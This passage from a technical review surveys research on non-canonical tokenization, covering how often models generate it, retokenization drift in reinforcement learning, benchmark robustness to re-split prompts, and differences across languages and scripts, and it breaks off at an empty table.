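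When Vieira and colleagues tested canonicality by construction on GPT-2 small and medium, it added very little to ordinary further training. Ordinary further training on newspaper text reduced the small model's loss from about 201 bits to 143.7, and training with the blocking built in reduced it to 143.6. They suggest that training a model this way from scratch might help more.

A better fit to held-out text does not guarantee better writing. Chatzi and colleagues tested whether local blocking improves generated text, using a fast version that adds random noise to each token's log-probability, ranks the tokens and takes the first one that keeps the sequence canonical. They took German outputs back to the token where they had become non-canonical and generated new continuations with and without blocking. Across four tasks and two models, scores with blocking were the same or up to 0.02 lower,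 on scales with a maximum of 1. These differences are mostly too small to be reliable, but they are no evidence that the non-canonical tokens were harming the text. Blocking does solve the pricing problem, since each text then has only one possible token count.

### Re-encoded text in reinforcement learning

Non-canonical output can also cause trouble in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of good answers more likely. If the training software stores only the text and encodes it again, it may train the model on tokens the model never chose. The team behind Agent Lightning, Microsoft Research's training software, describes this problem in *No More Retokenization Drift*, a 2025 post on the blog of vLLM, a program for running models. In their example, a model writes "HAVING" as H/AVING, and re-encoding turns it into HAV/ING.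 According to the post, this happens constantly in practice.

Dong and Qin measured how often models generate non-canonical tokenizations. They sampled 2,048 replies from each of four models in three settings: three-digit addition, school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark in a chat format, and GSM8K problems without a chat format. The table gives the share of replies whose tokens changed on re-encoding.

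| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

The mismatch affected at most 0.08% of all tokens in any setting. The replies were short (at most 200 tokens), and the sampling method excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which probably removed some non-canonical choices. Longer replies or less restrictive sampling would presumably give higher rates.

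Dong and Qin split tokens on purpose to find out how much a mismatch could matter. Splitting one token in each addition reply, or about one in 25, changed a single training update by 0.556 times as much as using a different batch of replies. But that rate of splitting is about fifty times the highest natural rate they found. They also trained 18 pairs of models on fixed sets of GSM8K replies, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs, and by 1.6 percentage points on average over all 18 (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). The effect of natural mismatches is still unknown, though these results suggest that it is small.

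Agents call a model repeatedly and use tools in between, which creates more chances for a mismatch because each new call contains the earlier text. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) lists re-encoding among the reasons the tokens of one call may not match the beginning of the next. Mismatches may also arise at boundaries between the model's text and a tool's output. Dong and Qin checked 8,564 such boundaries in GSM8K's reference solutions and found that encoding both sides together changed the tokens at only 19. In all 19, an equals sign merged with the decimal point or minus sign after it.

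The usual remedy is to store the original token IDs. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives the rule that decoded tokens should never be re-encoded. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that keeps the IDs of everything the model has written and tokenizes only new messages, such as tool results. Miles, the training software in LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), also checks its stored tokens against a fresh encoding of the conversation. The check compares the decoded text, so it ignores differences in segmentation alone but still catches changes such as an added space.

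### Do larger models do it less?

The commenter who measured 0 to 5% of tokens also found that the rate fell as models got larger, strongly within a model family and less clearly between families. One of the post's authors replied that their own measurements, which included a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, did not show this decline. But the commenter had counted tokens, while the authors had counted generations with at least one non-canonical token.

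These two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a small model has a 0.1% risk per token and writes 200-token answers, while a larger one has half the risk but writes 1,000 tokens. About 18% of the small model's answers would be non-canonical, compared with 39% of the larger model's.

Dong and Qin's figures fall as the Qwen models get larger, but the smallest model also belongs to an older generation. The rates implied by Vieira and colleagues' results show no steady trend with size, since Llama's 3-billion-parameter model has a higher canonical rate than the 1-billion or 8-billion model. Differences in what the models write, and at what length, could hide an effect of size in these results. A fair test would have models from one family write texts of the same length on the same subjects.

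### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation is underfitting, meaning that the models have not fully learned the pattern in their training data. The softmax function never gives a token zero probability, so some non-canonical output is inevitable. It should be most common where the model has had the least training data, which fits the high rates in less common languages. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* casts doubt on underfitting because models seem to learn to handle other segmentations even though their training doesn't require it. This argument is stronger for reading than for writing, since a model could process many segmentations correctly and still generate them only by mistake.

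Underfitting alone does not predict which alternative a model will generate. Some alternatives follow the structure of words, as with Gemma's preference for tongue/less, but H/AVING keeps the ending "ing" attached, whereas the canonical split separates it. Vieira and colleagues found a Wikipedia passage for which GPT-2 gave the canonical sequence only 2.7% of the probability, and the most likely alternatives differed mainly in how they divided spaces and line breaks.

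Copying is the best explanation for key/board, because the prompt contains the two words separately and the model only has to repeat them. It may also explain why GPT-4o mini kept using the same unusual split once it had started. Without such a prompt, a model might still produce an unusual split by choosing a familiar word and then adding an ending. This would fit Dong and Qin's finding that re-encoding merged tokens the model had written separately in 201 of 274 mismatches and split a token in only 8. However, most words have many more finer segmentations than coarser ones, so random errors would produce a similar imbalance.

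## English benchmark scores on randomly split and character-level prompts

Models seldom generate non-canonical tokenizations but can often interpret them. Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models the same English questions in canonical, random and character-level tokenizations and compared the scores. They drew each random tokenization uniformly from the segmentations finer than the canonical one. The models had no extra training for such prompts.

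The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Eleven of the 20 benchmarks were multiple-choice, with an instruction to return only the answer. Zheng and colleagues call the other nine short-answer benchmarks, although some require longer replies, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems. One of the nine, AlpacaEval, has no correct answers, so a judge model compares the reply to a re-split prompt with the reply to the canonical one. A score of 50% means the two are equally good.

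Their main measure is retention, the score on non-canonical input as a percentage of the score on canonical input. These are the averages over all 20 benchmarks:

| Model | Random | Character-level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The abstract gives only Qwen's figures, which are by far the best. Results also varied widely between benchmarks. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage scores with canonical, random and character-level prompts, in that order. ARC-Challenge contains the harder of ARC's school science questions, Winograd tests whether a model can identify which of two things a pronoun refers to, TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and DROP tests reasoning about a passage.

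| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86.4 / 84.6 / 83.8 | 76.2 / 62.1 / 53.8 | 77.0 / 39.6 / 32.4 |
| Winograd | 72.4 / 55.6 / 45.8 | 74.4 / 65.0 / 61.4 | 72.4 / 63.8 / 53.4 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 / 69.0 / 66.2 | 76.6 / 66.8 / 63.0 | 70.0 / 47.8 / 35.2 |
| GSM8K | 87.3 / 81.2 / 78.8 | 82.0 / 70.3 / 66.0 | 73.9 / 50.8 / 38.1 |
| DROP | 88.2 / 87.4 / 88.2 | 88.8 / 88.2 / 83.8 | 77.0 / 71.4 / 69.4 |

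Qwen scored the same on DROP whether it received ordinary tokens or single characters, but it lost 26.6 points on Winograd. OLMo lost almost half its score on GSM8K but less than 8 points on DROP. Small differences mean little because of sampling error. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Zheng and colleagues used 500 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points.

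### Correcting for guessing

Retention makes multiple-choice results look better than they are, because a model that can't read a question with four options will still get about 25% by guessing. A fairer measure is the share of the margin above chance that remains:

corrected retention = (non-canonical score − chance) / (canonical score − chance)

With character-level prompts, OLMo's score on ARC-Challenge fell from 77.0 to 32.4, a retention of 42%. Its margin above chance fell from 52.0 points to 7.4, a retention of only 14%. Correcting for chance hardly changes Qwen's result on the same benchmark. Qwen retained 97% of its score and 96% of its margin above chance, which fell from 61.4 points to 58.8.

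Six of the benchmarks have four or five options per question: ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, MMLU, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. This table applies the correction to each and averages the results.

| Model | Random: retention | Random: corrected | Character-level: retention | Character-level: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 92% | 92% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 75% | 71% | 57% |
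| OLMo 2 7B | 60% | 40% | 45% | 17% |

The main finding holds for Qwen, which answers these questions nearly as well when the text is split into single characters as when it is tokenized normally. But OLMo scores close to chance on the character-level prompts, so the models differ much more than their average retention suggests.

Scores on two-option questions are harder to interpret because even a good score is not far above chance. Qwen's 45.8% on Winograd with character-level prompts is below the 50% expected from guessing, although its retention is 63%. On Winogrande, a larger and harder version of the same test, Qwen scored 46.0% with canonical prompts and 41.4% with randomly split ones. That is 90% retention, but the canonical score was already below chance.

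A score below chance may result from sampling error or from how researchers mark the answers. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) look only at the first token of each MMLU reply and count anything other than A, B, C or D as wrong. Under a rule like this, a model that understands the question but replies with a sentence gets no credit.

The format of a model's replies can greatly affect its score. Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen3 4B often ignored the instruction to return only a letter. Its average ARC score across their 27 languages was 38.3% with canonical prompts and rose by more than a quarter when they split the prompts at random. The correction for guessing assumes that a model always picks one of the options. If non-canonical prompts make invalid replies more common, corrected retention will underestimate how much the model understood.

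### Finer segmentations do more harm

Character-level prompts generally lowered scores more than random ones. To test whether this was part of a steady trend, Zheng and colleagues produced prompts with BPE-dropout at nine settings, grouped them by length ratio and compared the groups' average retention. Retention fell as the length ratio rose. The trend was statistically significant under Kendall's tau (p = 0.003), which tests how consistently one quantity falls as another rises. A fall at every step across six groups would give about the same p-value. The test uses only the order of the groups, so it doesn't measure how steep the decline was.

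Jain and colleagues found a similar trend in programming, where OLMo 2 7B failed more often as they split more of the canonical tokens in the prompt. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests. For each problem, they made 30 versions of the prompt at each of five splitting rates, from 20% to 100%.

Finer segmentation also makes the prompt longer, and the added length might cause some of the drop in accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi tried to separate the effect of length from that of segmentation by using only non-canonical prompts of almost the same length as the canonical ones. On the English version of ARC, accuracy was 87.9% for non-canonical prompts up to 5% longer, compared with 88.0% for canonical prompts.

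This result can't settle the question for English. Most common English words are single tokens, and splitting one always adds at least one token, so a prompt that grows by no more than 5% must leave most of its words intact. The result shows that splitting a few words does little harm, but not whether splitting many would be harmless at the same length. Length alone can't be a serious obstacle for every model, since Qwen3 8B stayed close to its canonical accuracy in English even with the finest segmentations Ghosh and Jyothi tried.

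### Short answers and canonical replies

All three models in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had higher average retention on short-answer benchmarks than on multiple-choice ones. The gap ranged from 2.2 points for Qwen with randomly split prompts to 6.2 for OLMo with character-level prompts. Correcting for guessing widens the gap, because it lowers most of the multiple-choice figures but hardly changes the short-answer ones, where a model has almost no chance of guessing the right name or number.

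Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models benefit from their own replies. They observed that the models consistently answered in canonical tokens, even when the prompt was split into single characters. As a reply gets longer, more of the recent text is therefore in the form the model was trained on. In a multiple-choice test, the model has to answer at once, using only the re-split prompt.

If this were the main reason, retention should be highest where models write the most before answering, but the scores don't show that. With character-level prompts, Llama retained 80% of its score on GSM8K, where it can write out its working, and 82% on TriviaQA, where the answer is usually a few words. OLMo retained 52% on GSM8K and 50% on TriviaQA. However, a worked solution has more steps that can go wrong, which may hide a benefit from writing more.

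Better support comes from Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They inserted a random invisible character after every character of the GSM8K problems, which breaks up the words and adds noise. Qwen3 30B solved 43.4% of these problems. When they showed it one example of a reply that first restates the problem in clean text, it solved 78.8%. Restating the problem removes the noise as well as the unusual segmentation, so the benefit may be smaller when segmentation is the only difficulty.

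They also found that models restated the problems in ordinary tokens. Qwen wrote "the" as one token even when the example reply was split into single characters. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, usually repeated an unusual split once it had written one itself. When Zhuo and colleagues split the text into characters without adding noise, the models solved the problems without restating them or remarking on the tokenization.

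Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Ghosh and Jyothi found greater losses on short-answer tasks than on multiple-choice ones. For Qwen3 8B, randomly split prompts lowered scores by an average of 16% on the two short-answer benchmarks and 9% on the four multiple-choice ones. But Gemma 3 12B lost less on short-answer tasks than on multiple-choice ones when prompts were split into single characters. The comparison includes only two short-answer benchmarks and averages over many languages, and models handle such prompts much worse in some of those languages than in English. Neither study compares the two formats on the same questions, which would be the clearest test.

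### Larger models within a family

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models of different sizes on ARC-Easy, the easier set of science questions. Its results for Qwen2.5 7B are close to those of Zheng and colleagues (a loss of 2.3 points in one study and 3.6 in the other), so it is reasonable to combine the two sets of results in one table. The table ranks the models by canonical accuracy. The rows for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B come from Zheng and colleagues, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues.

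| Model | Canonical | Character-level | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | 93.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.3 | 85.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.3 | 69.8 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 89.6 | 65.1 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | 52.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0 | 53.3 | 33.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 85.4 | 36.4 | 49.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.5 | 25.1 | 58.4 |

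Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger models lost far fewer points than the smaller ones. The smallest Qwen model answered nearly 90% of the questions correctly with canonical prompts, but lost more than ten times as many points as the 7-billion-parameter version. Mistral 7B dropped to 25.1%, almost exactly the score expected from guessing.

Zhuo and colleagues extended the comparison to larger and newer models, using character-level prompts for GSM8K. Since the answers are numbers, guessing hardly matters.

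| Model | Canonical | Character-level | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | 41% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 | 69% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.9 | 86.4 | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.2 | 86.8 | 93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 94.6 | 91.5 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 69.6 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 94% |

Most of the improvement in the Qwen3 family comes between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and larger models have little left to gain on this benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B did about as well here as in Zheng and colleagues' test, where its score fell from 82.0% to 66.0%.

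Model size may have this effect because larger models know more about spelling. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research which found that token embeddings contain information about the letters in each token, especially in larger models. Ordinary training may encourage models to learn spelling. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "dictionary" as a single token but "dictionaries" as diction/aries, so the two words share no token. A model that knows how tokens are spelled can still connect them, and the same knowledge would help it recognise a word in an unfamiliar segmentation.

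### Does general strength explain it?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that stronger models are generally more robust, because their three models ranked in the same order on average accuracy and retention. With only three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. The nine models in the ARC-Easy table are better evidence. In 34 of the 36 pairs, the model with the higher canonical score lost fewer points.

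Size does not explain the differences between families. Mistral 7B lost more than twice as many points as the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B. Yang and colleagues looked for causes in the models' design, including whether a model uses the same table of embeddings for input and output, and found none. Qwen2.5's two smaller models share the table and the 7-billion-parameter one does not, but robustness rose with size regardless. Yang and colleagues also could not identify any way that Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how many preceding tokens each layer can attend to, accounted for its losses.

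Models with the same canonical score can lose very different amounts of accuracy when the tokenization changes. Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B both scored 70.0% on TriviaQA with canonical prompts, but with character-level prompts Qwen lost 3.8 points and OLMo lost 34.8. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo was slightly more accurate than Llama with canonical prompts (77.0% compared with 76.2%), but more than 20 points less accurate with character-level ones. In these cases, robustness must depend on something besides how well the model can do the task.

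Ghosh and Jyothi argue that robustness is not just a by-product of a stronger model. Averaged over their benchmarks and languages, Gemma 3 12B scored 74.4% with canonical prompts and Qwen3 8B scored 64.7%, but character-level prompts lowered Gemma's score by 20.9% and Qwen's by only 16.1%. Ghosh and Jyothi also compared three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematical word problems. From 4 to 14 billion parameters, canonical accuracy stayed at about 45%, while the loss from randomly split prompts shrank from 21.1% to 16.2%.

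In Jain and colleagues' programming tests, model families that solved more HumanEval problems with canonical prompts usually also solved more with re-split ones. But the gap between the two scores varied by family, from smallest for Qwen3 8B to much larger for Gemma and Pythia. The scores are not fully comparable, because Jain and colleagues sampled tokens at random for the canonical prompts but always took the most probable token for the re-split ones.

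General strength is probably a useful predictor because stronger models tend to be larger and better trained, and some aspect of that training also helps them read unusual segmentations. Published comparisons between finished models can't isolate the cause, because the models differ in size, data and training methods. *TokSuite* (2025), a project on the effects of tokenizer choice, comes closer to a controlled comparison by training models of the same design with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. As size increased, average accuracy on the project's own benchmark rose from 78% to 93%, but robustness hardly changed, apart from a modest improvement on noisy text. These results suggest that size alone may not be enough, but they are only indirect evidence about re-tokenization because the tests alter the text as well as its tokens.

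### Testing commercial models

Researchers can give an open model any list of token IDs. Commercial chat services generally accept only text, which the provider's tokenizer encodes canonically, so a customer can't send "the" as the two tokens "t" and "he".

The invisible characters used by Zhuo and colleagues, Unicode variation selectors, offer a partial way around this. They normally change the appearance of the preceding symbol but have no visible effect on ordinary letters. Placing one after each letter stops the tokenizer from merging the letters, so "the" becomes six tokens, three of which are selectors. Zhuo and colleagues developed the method to discourage cheating in online exams, where a student who copies a question into a chatbot also copies the hidden characters.

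Adding invisible characters lowers scores much more than splitting the text does. On GSM8K, Qwen3 30B scored 94.1% with canonical prompts, 91.4% with plain character-level prompts and 43.4% with one invisible character after each visible one. A low score under this method is therefore weak evidence that a model handles segmentation badly, but a high score is evidence that it handles segmentation well. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which writes out long chains of reasoning, fell from 94.4% to 88.5% with one invisible character and 70.6% with three. DeepSeek-Chat fell from 96.3% to 82.2% with one and 32.8% with three.

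DeepSeek's models are much larger than those in most of these experiments, and their results suggest that larger models can also read words from single characters. But DeepSeek's models have public parameters, as do the Qwen and Llama models that Zhuo and colleagues tested. Zhuo and colleagues did not try the method on closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, for which it would be most useful.

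## Differences between languages and scripts

Most tokenizers represent English more efficiently than other languages, because their vocabularies come largely from text in English and other languages that use the Latin alphabet. Robustness in English may therefore not carry over to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this in 27 languages with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They re-split the whole prompt, including the instructions and answer options, except for the system prompt and special markers. They sampled tokenizations uniformly from all valid token sequences and averaged the results over five random seeds.

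Two of the six benchmarks, MGSM (word problems) and MLQA (finding the answer to a question in a passage), require short answers. The other four are multiple-choice: Multi-ARC, Multi-HellaSwag, Global-MMLU-Lite and Belebele (a reading test). The table gives the average relative drop, so a fall from 60% to 54% counts as a drop of 10%.

| Model | Canonical score | Drop, random | Drop, character-level |
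|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

With character-level prompts, the same Llama model lost about twice as much performance in this study as in the English tests by Zheng and colleagues. The benchmarks differ, but both studies split English words into the same single characters, so the sampling rule can't explain the gap.

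On Multi-ARC, all three models lost relatively little accuracy in English. Qwen also remained stable in Portuguese, Russian and French, even with very fine segmentations, but lost more accuracy in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Gemma remained fairly accurate with moderately fine segmentations in Spanish, German, French and Russian, but its accuracy fell sharply in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque as the segmentations became finer. Llama lost a lot of accuracy even in German, French and Portuguese. Ghosh and Jyothi attribute these differences partly to the amount of training text in each language. But Qwen and Gemma lost accuracy in both Dutch and Basque, and far more text exists in Dutch, so the amount of text is probably not the whole explanation.

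### Fragmentation rate

The fragmentation rate is the average number of canonical tokens per word in a language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports rates for Llama 3.1's tokenizer of 1.39 in English, 2.03 in French and 2.12 in German, based on a small sample of words. The differences are much larger between scripts. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compared translations of the same texts into 111 languages. Qwen3's tokenizer produced over four times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and about ten times as many for Odia, although the Odia text had a similar number of characters. A language's script predicted these ratios better than the amount of digital text and other resources available in that language.

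Ghosh and Jyothi found that languages with higher fragmentation rates were more sensitive to re-splitting. They also looked for this relationship within single languages. They used logistic regression to estimate how the model's odds of answering a re-split Multi-ARC question correctly depended on whether it had answered the canonical version correctly and how fragmented the question's canonical tokenization was.

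For English, the coefficient for fragmentation was −1.11 (p = 0.021), so one extra token per word would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^−1.11, or about 0.33. English questions seldom differ by that much, but 0.2 extra tokens per word would still lower the odds by about a fifth. The coefficient was similar for Chinese (−0.97) but close to zero for Basque (−0.14) and Italian (−0.15), so the relationship may be weak in some languages.

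The regression does not show that fragmentation causes the failures. Tokenizers usually split rare and technical words into more pieces, and these words may be harder for a model to recognise for other reasons. Including the canonical answer in the regression controls for this only partly, because a model can answer two questions correctly but with much lower confidence on one of them.

### Languages that are already in small pieces

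Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of their main comparison: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen's canonical tokenization of these languages is already close to character-level, so there is little left to split. They counted the valid tokenizations of sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. A typical Gujarati sentence had roughly 13 tokenizations under Qwen's tokenizer and about 10^60 under Gemma's. Many Armenian sentences had only one under Qwen's. Llama does not officially support any of the nine languages, so only Gemma was suitable for a meaningful test.

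*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) explains why so many of these languages come from South Asia. Many tokenizers cut text into chunks before merging, and they treat a word as an unbroken run of letters. Scripts such as Devanagari, Bengali and Tamil write most vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and the Unicode standard classifies these signs as marks, not letters. The rule therefore cuts the word at every vowel sign, and BPE cannot merge across the cuts. GPT-2's version of the rule splits the six-character word for "Nepali", which contains three vowel signs, into six chunks.

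More training text does not solve this problem. When Regmi and colleagues raised the share of Nepali in a tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95%, the fragmentation rate fell only from 4.84 to 4.76. Changing the letters-only rule so that marks count as parts of words lowered the rate from 4.78 to 1.58 in an otherwise identical tokenizer. They report that Qwen3's tokenizer uses the letters-only rule and Qwen3.5's does not, so newer Qwen models may behave differently in these languages. Armenian writes its vowels as ordinary letters, so the rule cannot explain the fragmentation there. Qwen's vocabulary presumably contains very few longer Armenian tokens.

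Ghosh and Jyothi report separate Multi-ARC results for seven of the nine languages. Character-level prompts lowered Qwen's scores by an average of about 9% and Gemma's by about 24%. In Bengali, for example, Qwen fell from 57.7% to 53.0% and Gemma from 65.6% to 47.0%. Qwen's prompts barely changed, so its smaller losses don't show that it understands these languages better. The losses also show that sensitivity cannot keep rising as a language's canonical tokenization becomes more fragmented, because character-level splitting changes nothing when the canonical tokens are already single characters.

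### Sequence length and token boundaries

In Ghosh and Jyothi's length-matched test, non-canonical tokenization barely changed accuracy in English but caused larger losses in many other languages. The test used non-canonical Multi-ARC prompts with length ratios between 0.95 and 1.05. The canonical scores match those of Qwen3 8B in the main experiment. The test covers 24 languages, including Nepali but not Japanese, Korean, Swahili or Thai. This table gives selected results for prompts up to 5% longer.

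| Language | Canonical | Up to 5% longer | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 80.9 | 81.3 | +0.4 |
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 | −0.1 |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 | −0.2 |
| German | 83.0 | 81.5 | −1.5 |
| Indonesian | 82.0 | 78.0 | −4.0 |
| Hindi | 66.9 | 62.5 | −4.4 |
| Basque | 45.6 | 41.1 | −4.5 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 | −5.3 |
| Nepali | 57.6 | 50.8 | −6.8 |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 | −7.8 |

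A few extra tokens are unlikely to lower Hungarian's score by almost 8 points, so the position of the token boundaries must matter. Scores also fell in nine of the 12 languages with results when the non-canonical prompts had no more tokens than the canonical ones, which supports this conclusion. In Ukrainian, the score fell from 78.6% to 70.9%. But these figures are probably less reliable, since many questions may have no non-canonical tokenization that short.

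Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that the performance gap "largely persists" at equal length, but in their results it appears to shrink by more than half. The average loss across the 24 languages was 8.5% for unrestricted random tokenizations and 3.9% for prompts up to 5% longer. This difference may not be due to length, because the length-matched prompts probably also kept more of their canonical tokens.

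The same problem affects comparisons between languages. Length-matched English prompts keep most of their words intact. But a word that already has three tokens can be split in different places without adding tokens, so a length-matched Hungarian prompt may contain many more altered words. A fairer comparison would alter the same share of words in each language.

### Matching translated sentences

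Ghosh and Jyothi also tested whether re-splitting changes a model's internal representation of a sentence. They represented each FLORES-200 sentence by the final hidden state of its last token. They then searched the sentences in another language for the one whose vector was closest in direction, measured by cosine similarity. The score was the share of searches that found the correct translation.

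Canonical tokenization gave the best results in all three models. Qwen's scores were the most stable. Gemma's were the lowest overall and very sensitive to re-splitting, even though Gemma had the highest average score on the question-answering benchmarks. The last hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token, so it may summarize a sentence poorly even when the model understands the sentence well enough to answer questions about it.

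Chinese, Japanese and Korean generally had smaller losses with character-level tokenization. Their written words usually have few characters, so splitting them into characters changes them less than it changes German or English words. Thai was the most sensitive language in every model. Thai and Chinese are both written without spaces between words, so the lack of spaces alone can't explain Thai's sensitivity.

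High-resource European languages had the best canonical scores but also the largest losses, unlike in the benchmark results, where several of them held up well. Part of the difference between languages may be a floor effect. Retrieval accuracy in Yoruba, for example, was poor under every tokenization, so it could not fall much.

### Model size

Ghosh and Jyothi compared Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on four of the benchmarks. Each cell gives the score with canonical tokenization, followed by the relative drop with random tokenization. A negative drop means the score rose.

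| Benchmark | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLQA | 47.6 / 14.6% | 58.1 / 12.0% | 65.3 / 10.8% |
| MGSM | 44.3 / 21.1% | 45.9 / 19.9% | 45.3 / 16.2% |
| Global-MMLU-Lite | 25.9 / −26.9% | 59.9 / 9.0% | 58.1 / 7.5% |
| Multi-ARC | 38.3 / −28.0% | 78.3 / 8.5% | 78.4 / 7.2% |

The larger models lost less in every valid comparison, though the differences are modest. The 4B model's multiple-choice results are artefacts of its frequent failure to reply with a single letter. Its 25.9% on Global-MMLU-Lite is close to chance, whereas the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 60.5% to 77.0% for the same model on multilingual tests, depending on the language family, even without a written chain of reasoning. Splitting the prompt probably changed how often the model replied in the required form, since it can't have improved the model's knowledge.

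The MGSM scores also look suspicious, since they are far below the 93% that Qwen3 8B scored on English GSM8K problems in tests by Zhuo and colleagues. Some feature of the set-up, such as a limit on reply length, may have lowered the scores.

### Short answers and multiple choice again

Ghosh and Jyothi found that short-answer tasks suffer more than multiple-choice ones, the reverse of the English result, but this difference largely disappears after correcting for guessing. All four multiple-choice benchmarks have four options, so the last column of this table measures the loss as a share of the margin above the 25% expected from guessing. The correction is approximate because it uses scores averaged over languages.

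| Model and tokenization | Short answer | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random | 26% | 23% | 36% |
| Llama, character-level | 45% | 39% | 61% |
| Qwen, random | 16% | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen, character-level | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemma, random | 11% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma, character-level | 17% | 23% | 34% |

Short-answer tasks have the larger loss in five of the six rows without the correction. With the correction, multiple-choice tasks have the larger loss in every row but one, which agrees with the English results. The exception is Qwen with random tokenization, where short-answer tasks lose only about 2 points more.

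The choice of languages and tasks may also contribute. MGSM includes Thai and Japanese (*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, 2022), but the Multi-ARC results include neither. MLQA requires the model to extract a phrase from a re-split passage, so it could lose credit for a small copying error even if it processed the passage correctly.

### Training data, vocabulary and script

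Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that their study doesn't separate the possible causes, including a language's share of the vocabulary, its available resources and its representation in the training data. Script overlaps with all of these, as Chinese illustrates. Zheng and colleagues found that character-level prompts lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score only from 77.8% to 74.2% on a Chinese version of MMLU, and from 78.8% to 76.8% on Chinese mathematical problems. The script makes character-level splitting a mild change, but Qwen's developers also added common Chinese characters and words to the vocabulary, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), and probably trained the models on a lot of Chinese text.

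Experiments that train models from scratch can control some of these factors. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained models with 54 different tokenizers, keeping the design and training data the same in the main comparison. Tokenizer choice had a larger effect on how well the models predicted text in languages with less training data (a rank correlation of −0.52 across 31 languages). This fits the idea that a model with little data depends more on its particular tokens, although the experiment didn't re-split text after training. The amount of data and the writing system still overlapped too much to separate their effects fully.

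Giving a language a larger share of the vocabulary may not help without more training data. Meister and colleagues gave the largest shares of the tokenizer's training text to languages with little training data for the model. Predictions got worse for many of these languages, most of all for Tamil, which received the largest share. The researchers suspect the models saw too little text to learn good embeddings for the additional tokens.

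Script can also affect performance in ways that token count does not explain. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, asked models whether two names belonged to the same person. With prompts in Marathi, Qwen2.5 7B recognised 35.1% of matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, where names had about three times as many tokens. Automatically converting the names to Latin letters reduced their average length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 but did not reliably improve the answers, whereas using each person's established Latin spelling did. Changing the script, unlike re-tokenization, changes the text itself, but these results suggest that a model's familiarity with a written form can matter more than its token count.

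## Tasks on which a different segmentation raises accuracy

Non-canonical prompts lower scores on most standard benchmarks, but they can help when the canonical tokens obscure useful information. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks on which they expected accuracy to improve and tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on them without further training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Questions | Canonical | Non-canonical | Gain (points) |
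|---|---|---|---|---|
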